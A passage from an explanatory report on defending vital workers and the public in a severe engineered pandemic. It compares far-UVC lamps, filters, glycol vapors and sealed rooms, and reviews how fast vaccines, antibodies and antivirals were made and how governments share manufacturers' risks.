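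Damon Binder, another biosecurity researcher, had argued that filters were cheaper, assuming lamps cost $2,500 each. Kaufman responded by citing the Aerolamp's lower price, and Binder has since added it to his comparison. Light also travels farther in a large room, so each lamp cleans more air there, while a filter's output stays the same. The table gives the five-year cost of one equivalent air change per hour, with filters running at half speed to limit noise.

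| Room | AirFanta purifier | Box fan with MERV-13 filter | Corsi-Rosenthal box | Aerolamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 square meters, 2.5-meter ceiling | $106 | $158 | $190 | $53 |
| 240 square meters, 2.5-meter ceiling | $848 | $1,264 | $1,520 | About $270 |
| 240 square meters, 6-meter ceiling | $2,035 | $3,033 | $3,648 | About $370 |

The lamp figures for the two larger rooms are somewhat higher than Kaufman's $230 and $316, which don't appear to include the lamp's fading to 70% of its initial output over the five years.

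Comparing costs over five years makes sense for an office that wants cleaner air, but it makes the lamp look better than it would in an emergency lasting months, when the purchase price matters most. In the 30-square-meter room, RAND's $70 box-fan unit delivers 16 air changes per hour, or about $4 of purchase price per air change. The $500 lamp delivers 11.6, or about $43 per air change. Founders Pledge's *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction* also stresses that ultraviolet systems and wavelengths are hard to compare fairly.

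Kaufman's modeling makes it possible to redo RAND's calculation for lamps. A new Aerolamp is equivalent to supplying about 870 cubic meters of clean air per hour in the small room, 1,320 in the large one and 2,300 in the large, tall one. Supplying the equivalent of 12 billion cubic meters per hour would take between 5 and 14 million lamps and cost $2.6 to $7 billion. This estimate assumes a pathogen of average sensitivity to ultraviolet light.

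The industry is nowhere near that size. Far UV Technologies' *Krypton Disinfection Lighting* (October 2020) put output at several thousand units a month and forecast more than a million for 2021. That forecast deserves some skepticism because it comes from a sales brochure that also says the company's lamps do not fade at all. Making 5 million lamps would take over 80 years at 5,000 a month, and five years even at a million a year. The Aerolamp comes from a small, self-funded team that sells 3D-printed development kits, according to Manifund's *Make and sell UVC disinfectant lamps*. It uses the same brand of krypton-chloride lamp as the $2,500 product, so the cheaper design does not add a second source of the part that is hardest to get.

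Krypton-chloride lamps turn only 1 to 2% of their electricity into far-UVC light. One insider estimates that their price could fall to about a third of today's level, but not much further. Solid-state emitters, which are made like computer chips, could be 20 times cheaper, but the same insider estimates that mass production would take another five to ten years and up to hundreds of millions of dollars. One startup hopes to reach mass production sooner by using a crystal to convert light from ordinary blue lasers to far-UVC. Investors hesitate to pay for factories before there is a market, and the market stays small while lamps are expensive. Filters don't have this problem because people also buy them to remove smoke and pollen, which ultraviolet light does not do.

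The safety evidence is encouraging but limited, especially for eyes, damaged skin and people who are unusually sensitive to light. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, so a heavily lit room needs decent ventilation or filtration. Researchers don't yet know whether the lamps prevent infections in occupied rooms. In March 2025, Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on far-UVC, announced a five-year program that includes human and animal safety studies and the first large randomized trial, in about 50 real-world settings, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*. Far-UVC lamps are a good candidate for installation before an attack, but not for manufacturing after one has begun.

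### Glycol vapors

Triethylene glycol and propylene glycol are syrupy liquids that evaporate slowly. Their vapor condenses onto tiny airborne droplets and inactivates the pathogens inside. The vapor fills the room by itself, so nobody has to aim ultraviolet light or move all the air through a filter.

Doctors tested glycol vapor in a children's hospital over three winters between 1941 and 1944. Wards with the vapor had 96% fewer colds than wards without it. The trial was less strict than a modern one would be, and such a large effect is suspicious. Still, the US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledges considerable evidence that glycol vapors reduce airborne bacteria. Virologists also reported in 2023 that propylene glycol vapor makes airborne influenza and COVID-19 viruses noninfectious at concentrations well below what mammals tolerate.

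During the COVID-19 pandemic, EPA gave Georgia and Tennessee, and later Maryland, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Texas, emergency exemptions to use Grignard Pure, a triethylene glycol product, in some indoor spaces. The agency concluded that the product could kill 98% of airborne coronavirus but might irritate sensitive people, according to its news release quoted in *COVID-19 air treatment* (Monona, 2021). A 98% reduction equals about 3.9 air changes, so the product's effectiveness depends on how quickly it achieves that reduction. If it took an hour, it would modestly exceed RAND's target, while five minutes would equal 47 air changes per hour.

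The biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, makes a bold claim about supply. It calculates that the United States already produces enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space around the clock. The team puts US output at about 80,000 tonnes a year and the most effective concentration at 0.1 to 1 milligram per cubic meter. Ventilation keeps carrying the vapor away, so the yearly requirement per cubic meter of building is

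concentration × air changes per hour × 8,760 hours

At 0.1 milligrams and half an air change per hour, this comes to about 0.4 grams, and at 1 milligram and 3.4 air changes, about 30 grams. US output would therefore cover between 2.7 and 180 billion cubic meters. The country's industrial buildings contain about 3 billion, so the claim holds except at the very bottom of that range, where output falls slightly short.

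RAND's 4.8 billion cubic meters of vital workplaces would need between 6 and 390 tonnes of triethylene glycol a day, compared with US output of about 220 tonnes a day. Supply would not be the limit unless the pessimistic figures are right. The output figure is a rough estimate, which assumes that the US share of world production is the same as for ethylene glycol, a related chemical. The formula for the amount needed ignores vapor that walls and furniture absorb. Triethylene glycol is mainly used to dry natural gas, so diverting too much could interfere with the fuel supply that vital workers are meant to maintain.

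Getting the vapor into the air at the right dose would be harder. Each worker's 300 cubic meters needs at most about a gram an hour, which a small device can supply, but equipping every such space would take 16 million devices. The hospital in the 1940s heated the liquid, and a slow cooker with a fan might do the same. Theatrical fog machines already disperse glycol as droplets, as do ultrasonic humidifiers if filled with it, but droplets may not work as well as true vapor. Users also have to check the concentration. Under the emergency approval, EPA let them judge it by eye or use sensors that adjust the dose automatically, and required warning signs at every entrance. Millions of workplaces could put up signs within a day but could not get sensors that fast.

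Nobody has built and tested a simple disperser for this purpose on a large scale. BlueDot's *Systematically de-risk glycol vapors for blocking indoor airborne transmission* estimates that a focused team with a few million dollars could settle the main doubts about safety, effectiveness and deployment in 18 to 24 months. That is very little money for a method whose main ingredient already exists in such quantities. One reason nobody has spent it, according to Swett and Patel in *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, is that the federal government's advanced research programs concentrate on drugs and vaccines and don't cover filtration, far-UVC or glycol vapors. Swett and Patel both work at Blueprint Biosecurity, which promotes these technologies, but their claim about what the programs leave out is specific and easy to check.

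### Improvised clean rooms

If a disease spreads only from person to person, people at home are safe as long as they avoid visitors. Protecting them is harder in RAND's "saturating" scenario, in which the pathogen grows outdoors and drifts into buildings through any gap. The example that most worries researchers is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize them. In a saturating scenario, everyone would need a clean room to eat and sleep in, and vital workers would also have to go outside.

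Patel and colleagues calculate how clean such a room can be. Air enters through a filtered supply and through leaks, and an air cleaner inside removes some of what gets in. The indoor concentration, as a share of the outdoor one, is

(S × (1 − E) + L) / (S + L + λ)

S is the filtered supply, L the leakage and λ the indoor cleaning, all in air changes per hour, and E is the share of particles the supply filter stops. With one air change of supply through a filter that stops 99.99% of particles, one air change of indoor cleaning and no leaks, the air in the room is 20,000 times cleaner than the air outside. Leakage of a tenth of an air change per hour reduces that to 21 times. With that leak, raising the indoor cleaning from one air change to ten increases it to only about 110 times.

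Sealing the room therefore matters more than a better filter. A fan that pushes in enough filtered air also helps by keeping the pressure inside slightly higher, so air leaks outward. The materials are common. Tape and towels can close gaps, most American homes have fiberglass insulation that might serve as a crude filter, and the fan of a central heating system could supply the pressure. In rough preliminary tests, Coefficient Giving's researchers cut the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold with tape and towels alone. They want a tested guide that lets untrained households achieve a 1,000-fold reduction and maintain it for a week, but none exists yet. Households would also need a way to tell whether their room worked, and particle counters typically cost thousands of dollars.

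RAND's target for this scenario is air roughly 100 million times cleaner than the air outdoors, far beyond a 1,000-fold reduction. Patel and colleagues assume that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 pathogens per cubic meter over the first year and that inhaling one is enough to cause infection. A person breathes about 8,760 cubic meters of air in that time, which would contain about 88 million pathogens. In a room with air 1,000 times cleaner, they would still inhale ten pathogens an hour. That room would protect them only if the pathogen were about 100,000 times rarer or less infectious than RAND assumes. This is quite possible, since both assumptions are near the worst case, but nobody would know at the start whether it was true.

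To meet the full target, Patel and colleagues outline a sealed building whose air supply passes through two HEPA filters in a row, with pressurized tents inside for eating and sleeping. In theory, this gives a 200-million-fold reduction in the building and a far larger one in the tents. The calculation assumes that the second filter works as well as the first, but experiments at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested that it works slightly less well.

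Protecting workers outdoors is even harder. Someone wearing an elastomeric respirator with a protection factor of 200 would use up the year's allowance in 72 seconds. Spending four hours a day outdoors would require a factor of about 15 million, according to the formula. (Patel and colleagues give 43.8 million, which corresponds to 12 hours a day.) No mask that filters outside air is likely to come close to that factor. The remaining option is a gastight suit with its own air supply. Suits of roughly this kind cost $2,000 to $10,000 each, so equipping 16 million workers would cost $32 billion to $160 billion.

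Patel and colleagues assume that the pathogen takes a year to reach its full concentration outdoors, which would give factories more time than in the fast scenario. But factories would have to supply the whole population instead of 16 million workers. The early months would be the most important, because outdoor air would still be clean enough for people to build and install equipment. Patel and colleagues doubt that the country could stockpile everything it would need. They recommend finishing the research and testing the designs beforehand, so that manufacturers could start making air supply units, room liners and sealing kits as soon as the threat appeared.

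## Vaccines, antibodies and broad-spectrum drugs

In RAND's fast scenario, respirators and clean air have to protect vital workers only until day 130, when a vaccine reaches the whole population. COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever made against a new pathogen, took 326 days from the release of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorization, according to CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022). (CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international organization that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.) Clinical trials took most of that time, and factories then needed several more months to make the vaccines in quantity.

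### From sequence to dose

An mRNA vaccine delivers the genetic instructions for one of a pathogen's proteins. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to attack it. Scientists design the vaccine by choosing a protein and writing the mRNA sequence that encodes it. Moderna finalized the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) credits the quick choice of protein to earlier research on related coronaviruses.

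Production starts with bacteria, which multiply a DNA template. Enzymes copy the template into mRNA in a tank that contains no living cells, and mixers then wrap the mRNA in tiny particles of fat that carry it into the recipient's cells. In the last stage, called fill-finish, machines fill sterile vials or syringes and pack them. Before releasing a batch, the maker tests its identity, purity and strength. The standard sterility test keeps samples in nutrient broth for 14 days to see whether anything grows. Moderna finished its first trial batch 25 days after finalizing the mRNA sequence and shipped it 17 days later, after testing. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, day 65.

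Monoclonal antibodies are identical copies of a single antibody. They protect people as soon as they enter the blood, whereas a vaccine needs about two weeks to take effect. The drug company Eli Lilly and its partner AbCellera found the antibody bamlanivimab in blood from an early COVID-19 survivor and gave it to the first trial patient about three months later. To make an antibody, engineers insert its gene into hamster cells, grow the cells in larger and larger tanks for about a month, let them produce the antibody for about two weeks, and purify it.

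A small-molecule antiviral is an ordinary chemical that patients can often take as a pill. Pfizer began work on one, Paxlovid, in March 2020, starting from a compound it had made against SARS in 2003. It first made the new molecule that July, began human trials in February 2021 and received US authorization on December 22, 2021.

| Stage | mRNA vaccines (Moderna, Pfizer) | Antibody (bamlanivimab) | Antiviral (Paxlovid) |
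|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days | Weeks | About 4 months |
| Design to first trial dose | 9 weeks | About 3 months, including design | About 7 months |
| Start of efficacy trial to first result | 105 days | About 3 months | About 4 months |
| First result to authorization | 23 days | 54 days | 47 days |
| Bulk production, release tests and filling | 110 days at first, later about 60 | Several months | 6 to 8 months |
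| Sterility test, part of release | 14 days | 14 days | Not needed for pills |
| Authorization to first patient | 3 days | Days | Days |
| Whole path to authorization | 326 days | About 260 days | About 21 months |

The three products also require vastly different amounts of active ingredient. Pfizer's vaccine contains 30 micrograms of mRNA per dose, so two doses for each of RAND's 16 million vital workers would take just under a kilogram. A single 700-milligram dose of bamlanivimab for each worker would take about 11 tonnes, and a course of Paxlovid for each would take about 48 tonnes of its main ingredient.

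Eleven tonnes is a lot of antibody to grow in cells. If a 15,000-liter tank yields 4 grams per liter and purification loses a quarter of that, one batch gives 45 kilograms, or about 64,000 doses, and 16 million people need about 250 batches. If each batch occupies a tank for two weeks, 35 tanks could make them in 100 days, but such tanks are normally busy making drugs for cancer and arthritis. Eleven tonnes would also only be enough to treat people who are already ill. When Lilly tested the antibody as prevention in nursing homes, it cut residents' risk of COVID-19 by up to 80%, but at a dose six times as large.

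Even a pill can take months to produce in large quantities. Pfizer had made about 180,000 courses of Paxlovid by the end of 2021. It planned to make 6 million in the first quarter of 2022, 24 million in the second, and 120 million over the whole year. On that schedule it would have passed 16 million courses in early May, four and a half months after authorization. Making the drug takes a long series of chemical steps, so extra equipment raises monthly output but doesn't produce the first batch much sooner. Demand never came near 120 million courses, so we don't know whether Pfizer could have kept to the plan.

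### Influenza in 2009, COVID-19 in 2020

An influenza pandemic should be the easiest kind to make a vaccine for, because manufacturers produce a new flu vaccine every year and regulators treat a change of strain as an update that doesn't need a long efficacy trial. Even so, the 2009 vaccine took nine months from the first case to large-scale distribution, and deliveries reached full volume three months after the outbreak peaked, according to Gastfriend's *Manufacturing medical countermeasures against catastrophic biothreats*. In the United States, the autumn wave peaked in late October, less than three weeks after the first doses. The vaccine virus had grown poorly in the chicken eggs that most manufacturers used.

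| Milestone | 2009 influenza vaccine, United States | COVID-19 vaccines, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | April 15, 2009, first US case confirmed | January 11, 2020, genome released |
| First dose outside a trial | October 5, 2009 (day 173) | December 8, 2020 (day 332), for a vaccine with efficacy results |
| 100 million doses | Mid-December 2009, available to order (about day 245) | About February 2, 2021, given (day 388) |
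| 1 billion doses | Never | April 24, 2021 (day 469) |

China authorized several COVID-19 vaccines for limited use in July 2020, before their large trials had finished. A government facing a much deadlier disease might do the same, which would save months but risk giving millions of people a vaccine that doesn't work.

The two American campaigns expanded at a similar pace once they had begun. The influenza vaccine went from its first dose to 100 million available doses in about 74 days. COVID-19 vaccines took 88 days to reach 100 million doses given in the United States, and giving a dose takes longer than making it available. The influenza vaccine came too late because no doses were available for the first 173 days, and the lead time for COVID-19 vaccines was nearly twice as long.

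COVID-19 vaccines would have had a longer lead time if manufacturers had waited for trial results before preparing to produce them. *Vaccines for COVID-19*, written during the pandemic, describes the alternative as telescoped manufacturing. A company invests in the next step before it knows the results of the last one, and loses the money if the vaccine fails. The US government took on much of that risk through Operation Warp Speed.

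Even with advance production, supply lagged behind approval. By the end of 2021, regulators had authorized 32 COVID-19 vaccines, but King finds that only five arrived early enough and in large enough amounts to significantly reduce deaths worldwide. Those five prevented an estimated 17 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. The makers of all five could increase production quickly.

Pfizer expanded vaccine production by running many small mixers side by side to combine mRNA with fat. It had no time to develop a larger mixer, which might have made slightly different particles, and engineers would have had to find out why. With partners and contract plants, Pfizer and BioNTech made about 3 billion doses by the end of 2021. Moderna added capacity in identical modules but still delivered late to some European customers because its manufacturing partner could not find enough skilled workers.

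Novavax had the opposite experience. It had a vaccine candidate by April 8, 2020, and a trial in June 2021 showed about 90% efficacy. But the company had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only plant in 2019. It handed its process to factories in several countries, and the product's purity varied among them. European regulators and the World Health Organization (WHO) did not clear the vaccine until December 2021, based on production at a single Indian manufacturer, and US regulators did not authorize it until July 2022. Regulators approve a product together with the way a particular factory makes it, so the manufacturer has to prove that each additional factory's output matches.

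Governments can do some of that work before they know what the pathogen is. *Vaccine Preparedness for the Next Influenza Pandemic* recommends inspecting plants and confirming their processes before a pandemic, and settling how laboratories will release each batch.

### What manufacturing experts expected

*Building the global vaccine manufacturing capacity needed to respond to pandemics* (Sell, Gastfriend and colleagues, 2021) reports on 48 interviews that researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in 2018 and 2019, before COVID-19, with prominent people in public health, vaccine design and manufacturing. The interviewers described a sudden need for at least 2 billion doses and asked what the experts would do.

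Most of the experts doubted that manufacturers could increase production of a novel vaccine in time for a catastrophic pandemic. A government could stockpile vaccine, reserve spare capacity, pay for new factories or convert existing ones, but the experts expected all of this to add only modestly to supply in the first 12 months. Many plants make a single product with equipment built for it. Gastfriend estimated that converting a plant from one vaccine to another takes six to 12 months and building a new one takes three to five years. Workers can need months to learn a new process. Private companies won't pay for idle capacity, because they would have to earn the money back in a crisis that might come once in 50 years, at prices that voters would regard as extortion.

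Even for influenza, estimated vaccine capacity fell short of the WHO's goal, which was to give two doses to 70% of humanity within six months. That would take nearly 11 billion doses. Sell and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers could make 6.4 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in 12 months, less than a third of the rate needed, and some of their experts thought even this too high. A later survey, *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019*, raised the estimate to 8.31 billion if everything goes well, enough to give two doses to just over half the world, but 80% of the capacity is in high-income countries. Both estimates are for a full year of production, and *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* points out that full production can begin only after scientists have prepared and tested a suitable strain.

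COVID-19 struck soon after the experts made their forecast, which proved right for the first 12 months after the release of the genome but much too pessimistic after that. People around the world had received only about 30 million doses by the end of those 12 months. They had received 2 billion by early June 2021, almost 17 months after the release, and manufacturers had produced about 11 billion by the end of that year. Gastfriend had put his hopes in platform technologies, which use the same production process for many vaccines and change only the genetic code, but he expected them to take another five to 15 years. The pandemic brought the first mRNA vaccines to market far sooner.

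Sell and colleagues don't report how many of their 48 interviewees held each view, so "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. The industry's real capacity is poorly known. *What we know and don't know about global vaccine manufacturing capacity* reviewed 17 major studies and found that they define capacity differently and show little about how fast production could grow in an emergency.

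### The 100 Days Mission

After the first COVID-19 vaccines, CEPI set a goal of developing a vaccine in 100 days, less than a third of the time those had taken. Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, welcomed this 100 Days Mission in June 2021 and extended it to tests and drugs, according to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021). A CEPI official told Healio that COVID-19 had killed 200,000 people by day 100 and 1.6 million by the time the first vaccine became available (*CEPI's moon shot developing pandemic vaccines in 100 days*, 2022). Modeling that CEPI commissioned from Imperial College London suggests that having vaccines on day 100 could have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, according to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*.

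CEPI (2022) wants vaccines to be "ready for initial authorisation and manufacturing at scale" within 100 days after scientists recognize a pandemic pathogen, so most people would still be waiting for a dose on day 100. RAND's scenario assumes that this goal is met and allows 30 more days for the vaccine to reach everyone. Giving 340 million Americans one dose each in 30 days would require about 11 million doses a day, more than three times the peak US rate, reached in April 2021.

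How quickly a vaccine could be ready depends mainly on what scientists already know about the pathogen. A hundred days is most realistic when they have a vaccine against a close relative, with a known dose and safety record, and can start the large trial almost immediately. If they have a candidate but know little about its dose, they need at least 150 to 180 days. An unfamiliar pathogen would take at least 200 to 230 days. King cites a CEPI analysis that put the shortest possible time with current practices at 250 days. Defenders might still have a usable candidate if an attacker altered a well-studied virus, but the response could take longest if the attacker chose an obscure pathogen.

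The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on tests, drugs and vaccines had fallen again, and the United States had closed both Project NextGen, its program for better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of antiviral research centers. In August 2025 the US health department also canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. *Trump and mRNA technologies* argues that the American retreat weakens preparedness everywhere and may delay new vaccines. Defense budgets are one possible source of new money. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) describes proposals for health and defense ministries to plan investments and logistics together, partly because the same vaccines would protect against engineered pathogens.

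An Ebola outbreak has since tested the mission. On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the better-known Zaire Ebola virus. Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, describe the response from inside CEPI. Within two weeks, CEPI had funded three vaccines that use different technologies. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to produce, in bulk, enough of the University of Oxford's vaccine for the first trials. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. But by day 100, no vaccine had been approved.

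The efficacy trial, which tests whether a Bundibugyo vaccine prevents the disease, took far longer to begin. Its first participants received Oxford's vaccine on November 30, day 199. By then the outbreak had caused 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). In 2020, Moderna and Pfizer began their efficacy trials 198 days after the release of the genome. Six years of preparation had not made this step any faster, although a trial is much harder to run in eastern Congo, where public health services are weak, than in American cities.

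The trial's delay did not come from manufacturing, since the Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That supply may cover much of the need in an outbreak where vaccinators concentrate on the contacts of known patients, as this trial does, but it would provide only one dose for every 26 of RAND's 16 million vital workers. Lurie and Kelland still consider the 100-day goal within reach, though they work for the organization that set it. They also report that CEPI needed another $128 million to keep its program on schedule. An existing candidate helped a great deal in Rwanda's 2024 Marburg outbreak, where health workers began to receive an experimental vaccine within 10 days of the declaration because its developer already had doses.

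### Drugs that exist before the attack

A broad-spectrum drug made and stored before an attack would avoid most of these delays. Antibiotics come closest. Gastfriend says they are the only class of countermeasure that the world can already make in roughly the necessary quantities. Common antibiotics such as doxycycline and ciprofloxacin work against anthrax and plague if patients take them early and the strain is susceptible. The Soviet program developed resistant plague to remove this defense.

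Antivirals have a weaker record. Many target the machinery viruses use to copy their genes, because it is similar across whole families of viruses. Others strengthen the patient's defenses or limit damage from inflammation.

| Drug | What it acts on | Results in people |
|---|---|---|
| Remdesivir | Gene copying in many RNA viruses | Cut median recovery from COVID-19 in hospital from 15 days to 10 in one trial; in an Ebola trial, 53% of patients on it died, compared with about 34% on the best antibody treatment |
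| Molnupiravir | Gene copying in many RNA viruses | About 30% fewer COVID-19 hospitalizations and deaths among unvaccinated people; no reduction in a large, mostly vaccinated group |
| Favipiravir | Gene copying in many RNA viruses | Japan licensed it for new kinds of influenza; large COVID-19 trials found no clear benefit |
| Interferon lambda | The body's own antiviral response | One injection roughly halved hospital admissions and long emergency visits for COVID-19, from 5.6% to 2.7% |
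| Dexamethasone | Inflammation | Cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators from 41% to 29% |

No drug with these results would keep a workforce healthy through a disease as lethal as the one in RAND's scenario. Remdesivir had looked promising against Ebola in animals, but in patients it did much worse than antibodies made for that one virus. Timing is part of the problem, because antivirals work best in the first days, before the virus has multiplied. They therefore depend on fast tests and on pharmacies that already have the drug. Paxlovid is effective as early treatment in high-risk patients, but it did not significantly reduce infections when Pfizer gave it to people living with someone who had COVID-19.

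More specific drugs are easier to evade. By early 2023, coronavirus variants had naturally evolved resistance to every antibody against the virus that US regulators had authorized. An adversary could try to produce such resistance deliberately, using AI tools. Drugs that act on machinery that many viruses share are harder to evade, because changes to that machinery often make a virus less fit. Combining drugs that act in different ways makes evasion harder still. Interferon and dexamethasone act on the patient, so a change in one viral protein is less likely to defeat them.

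Few better drugs are on the way. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that most candidates are at an early stage. It also found that several, including favipiravir and remdesivir, had dropped out of development for some of the diseases it tracks because outbreaks faded or companies changed strategy. Before COVID-19, Gastfriend suggested that broad-spectrum antivirals might deserve funding even more than platform vaccines. Trials since then have shown how difficult these drugs are to develop, but they tested only a handful of molecules, most of them first developed for other viruses.

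### What AI can shorten

AI is improving fastest at design, which was already the shortest stage for mRNA vaccines. A perfect AI designer would have saved two days out of 326. AI could help more with antibodies, which defenders could design from the pathogen's sequence instead of waiting to isolate them from a survivor's blood. It could also help more with antivirals, where finding the molecule took Pfizer four months even with a head start. Kaelber expects these tools to produce cures before they cause harm. That may be true of discovery, but a cure must also go through later stages, including clinical trials, which an attacker doesn't need.

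AI may therefore be most useful before an outbreak. Cheap, reliable design makes it feasible to prepare and test candidates against many viral families in advance, which could shorten the response from 200 days to 100. CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine is one attempt to use AI in this way. In an emergency, AI could also prepare regulatory documents and forecast where infections will rise, so that researchers can enroll volunteers there. Models trained on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform can predict a new vaccine's shelf life, so developers do not have to wait months to measure it.

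Cells, by contrast, can only divide so fast. A frozen vial might hold 10 million hamster cells, and starting a 15,000-liter culture takes about 7.5 trillion. Growing that many takes nearly 20 doublings, or about three weeks at one doubling a day. Engineers can save time by freezing larger stocks of cells, but only if they already have the cell line for that antibody. The standard sterility test takes two weeks because slow-growing microbes need that long to appear. Faster methods exist, but each manufacturer has to show that its own method doesn't miss contamination.

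Trials also involve waits that no computer can remove. Pfizer's final analysis counted 162 cases of COVID-19 among about 18,000 placebo recipients. A severe epidemic would shorten the time needed to count that many cases. If it infected one person in a thousand each day and made nearly all of them ill, a group that size would produce 162 cases in nine days. But Pfizer started counting only 28 days after the first dose, a week after the second, because the immune system needs time to respond. US regulators also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. They could accept less for a disease that kills most of its victims, but they would then know less about the vaccine's rare side effects when everyone received it.

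### Should physical defenses come first?

*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, an essay by a researcher who used to work on far-UVC, argues that the field should give more attention to respirators, air filters and ultraviolet light. It reasons that prevention will fail at some point and that, in the worst cases, vaccines and antivirals would come far too late. It also favors air filters and lamps because they need little effort from people, who often wear masks badly or not at all.

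The essay also gives the best argument against its own case, which is that no law of physics prevents people from developing and deploying a vaccine within a day. Pathogens multiply exponentially, but engineers can multiply doses too, and most of the delays in 2020 came from rules, testing methods and a shortage of equipment. The history of mRNA vaccines supports this. In 2019, Gastfriend's forecast of five to 15 years would have made them look like a poor bet, yet within about two years they were saving millions of lives.

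The reply is a persuasive reason to fund research but a much weaker plan for an attack in the next few years. Even a vaccine injected on the first day would leave its recipient largely unprotected for about two weeks, during which an epidemic with RAND's doubling time grows about 17-fold. Antibodies would close that gap, but only if tonnes of them were ready. The author, who admits to a possible bias toward far-UVC, would shift resources only slightly toward physical defenses. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found this surprisingly modest, given how much more governments already spend on medical countermeasures than on physical defenses. The commenter also warned of "pandemic Maginot lines", strong defenses against an expected attack that an enemy goes around. This risk is a reason to have both physical and medical defenses.

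Vaccines and respirators also depend on each other, because respirators would have to protect workers until they are vaccinated. If a future response repeated the fastest stages of 2020 but started its efficacy trial on the day of the first human dose, instead of 133 days later, the first people would receive an authorized vaccine around day 200. The United States took about seven weeks to give its first 32 million doses. At that pace, 16 million vital workers would all have two doses by around day 250. Without better protection in the meantime, half of them would still be uninfected by then only if the epidemic's doubling time were about 11 days, rather than 3.43. Sixteen million elastomeric respirators could last that long with spare filters. Supplying one N95 per worker per day would take about 4 billion, nearly twice as many as for RAND's 130 days.

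## Purchase contracts and emergency powers

A mask maker that orders a new production line in an emergency spends money before it knows how long people will want masks. A vaccine maker that starts production during a trial doesn't yet know whether its product works. A government can take on part of either risk by contract, and it can use the law to require suppliers to fill certain orders first.

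### Why manufacturers hesitate

Suppose a company can build an N95 plant for $12 million. The plant takes five months to start up and then makes 3 million masks a month, which cost 60 cents each to make and sell for $1. The company's profit is

margin × monthly output × (months of demand − lead time) − cost of the plant

The plant earns $1.2 million a month, so it takes ten months of sales to recover its $12 million cost. Sales start five months after the order, so demand has to last 15 months for the company to break even. If demand lasts two years, the company makes $10.8 million. If it ends after nine months, the company has four months of sales and loses $7.2 million. With a 40% chance of demand lasting two years, the company breaks even on average, but a small company would want much better odds, because losing $7.2 million could bankrupt it.

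These costs are realistic, if slightly low. In May 2020 the US Defense Department agreed to pay 3M $126 million to increase N95 production by 26 million masks a month, starting in October. That is about $4.85 for each mask of added monthly capacity, compared with $4 in the example.

The company could break even on four months of sales by charging $1.60 a mask, and hospitals would probably pay that in a crisis. But many US states punish price gouging, and raising prices could damage the company's reputation with long-term hospital customers. 3M promised in 2020 not to raise its N95 prices.

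This plant is a worse investment if the disease is controlled quickly. In RAND's fast scenario, a vaccine reaches everyone on day 130, about three weeks before the plant would make its first mask.

Manufacturers remember how demand fell after earlier emergencies. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded during the 2009 influenza pandemic and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. In January 2020 its co-owner offered the US government the use of four idle N95 lines, but they would have been expensive to restart, and the government did not accept. Many of the American companies that started making masks later that year had closed or laid off workers by mid-2021, when cheap imports returned.

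### Who bears the loss

A guaranteed minimum order protects a manufacturer if demand ends early. If the government promises that the company in the example will sell at least 30 million masks, the plant is sure to pay for itself. If demand ends after nine months, the company will have sold 12 million, and the government must buy the other 18 million for $18 million, which it can store. If demand lasts two years, the guarantee costs the government nothing.

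The government could instead pay for the plant. That costs $12 million however long the emergency lasts, but the company doesn't have to raise the money, and the country keeps a factory instead of a stockpile of masks. If there is a 60% chance that demand ends early, the guarantee costs $10.8 million on average, so the expected costs are similar. A guarantee suits a company that can borrow against it, but a new company without credit may need the government to pay for its equipment.

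A vaccine or drug may itself fail. If a government promises to buy doses once regulators authorize them, the company bears that risk. The government can instead pay for production while trials are still running. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) calls this spending "at-risk" because taxpayers may end up owning doses that nobody can use.

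Companies also worry about lawsuits. In 1976, when the United States planned to vaccinate everyone against a new swine influenza, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the program stalled until Congress made the federal government liable instead. Under the current law, the PREP Act of 2005, once the health secretary issues a declaration, people harmed by a covered product generally cannot sue its maker except for willful misconduct. They can apply to a government fund, but it has paid only a small number of the thousands of COVID-19 claims it received, so the injured bear much of the loss. 3M and other makers hesitated to sell industrial N95 respirators to hospitals until Congress extended the law to cover them in March 2020, which had an immediate effect on supply.

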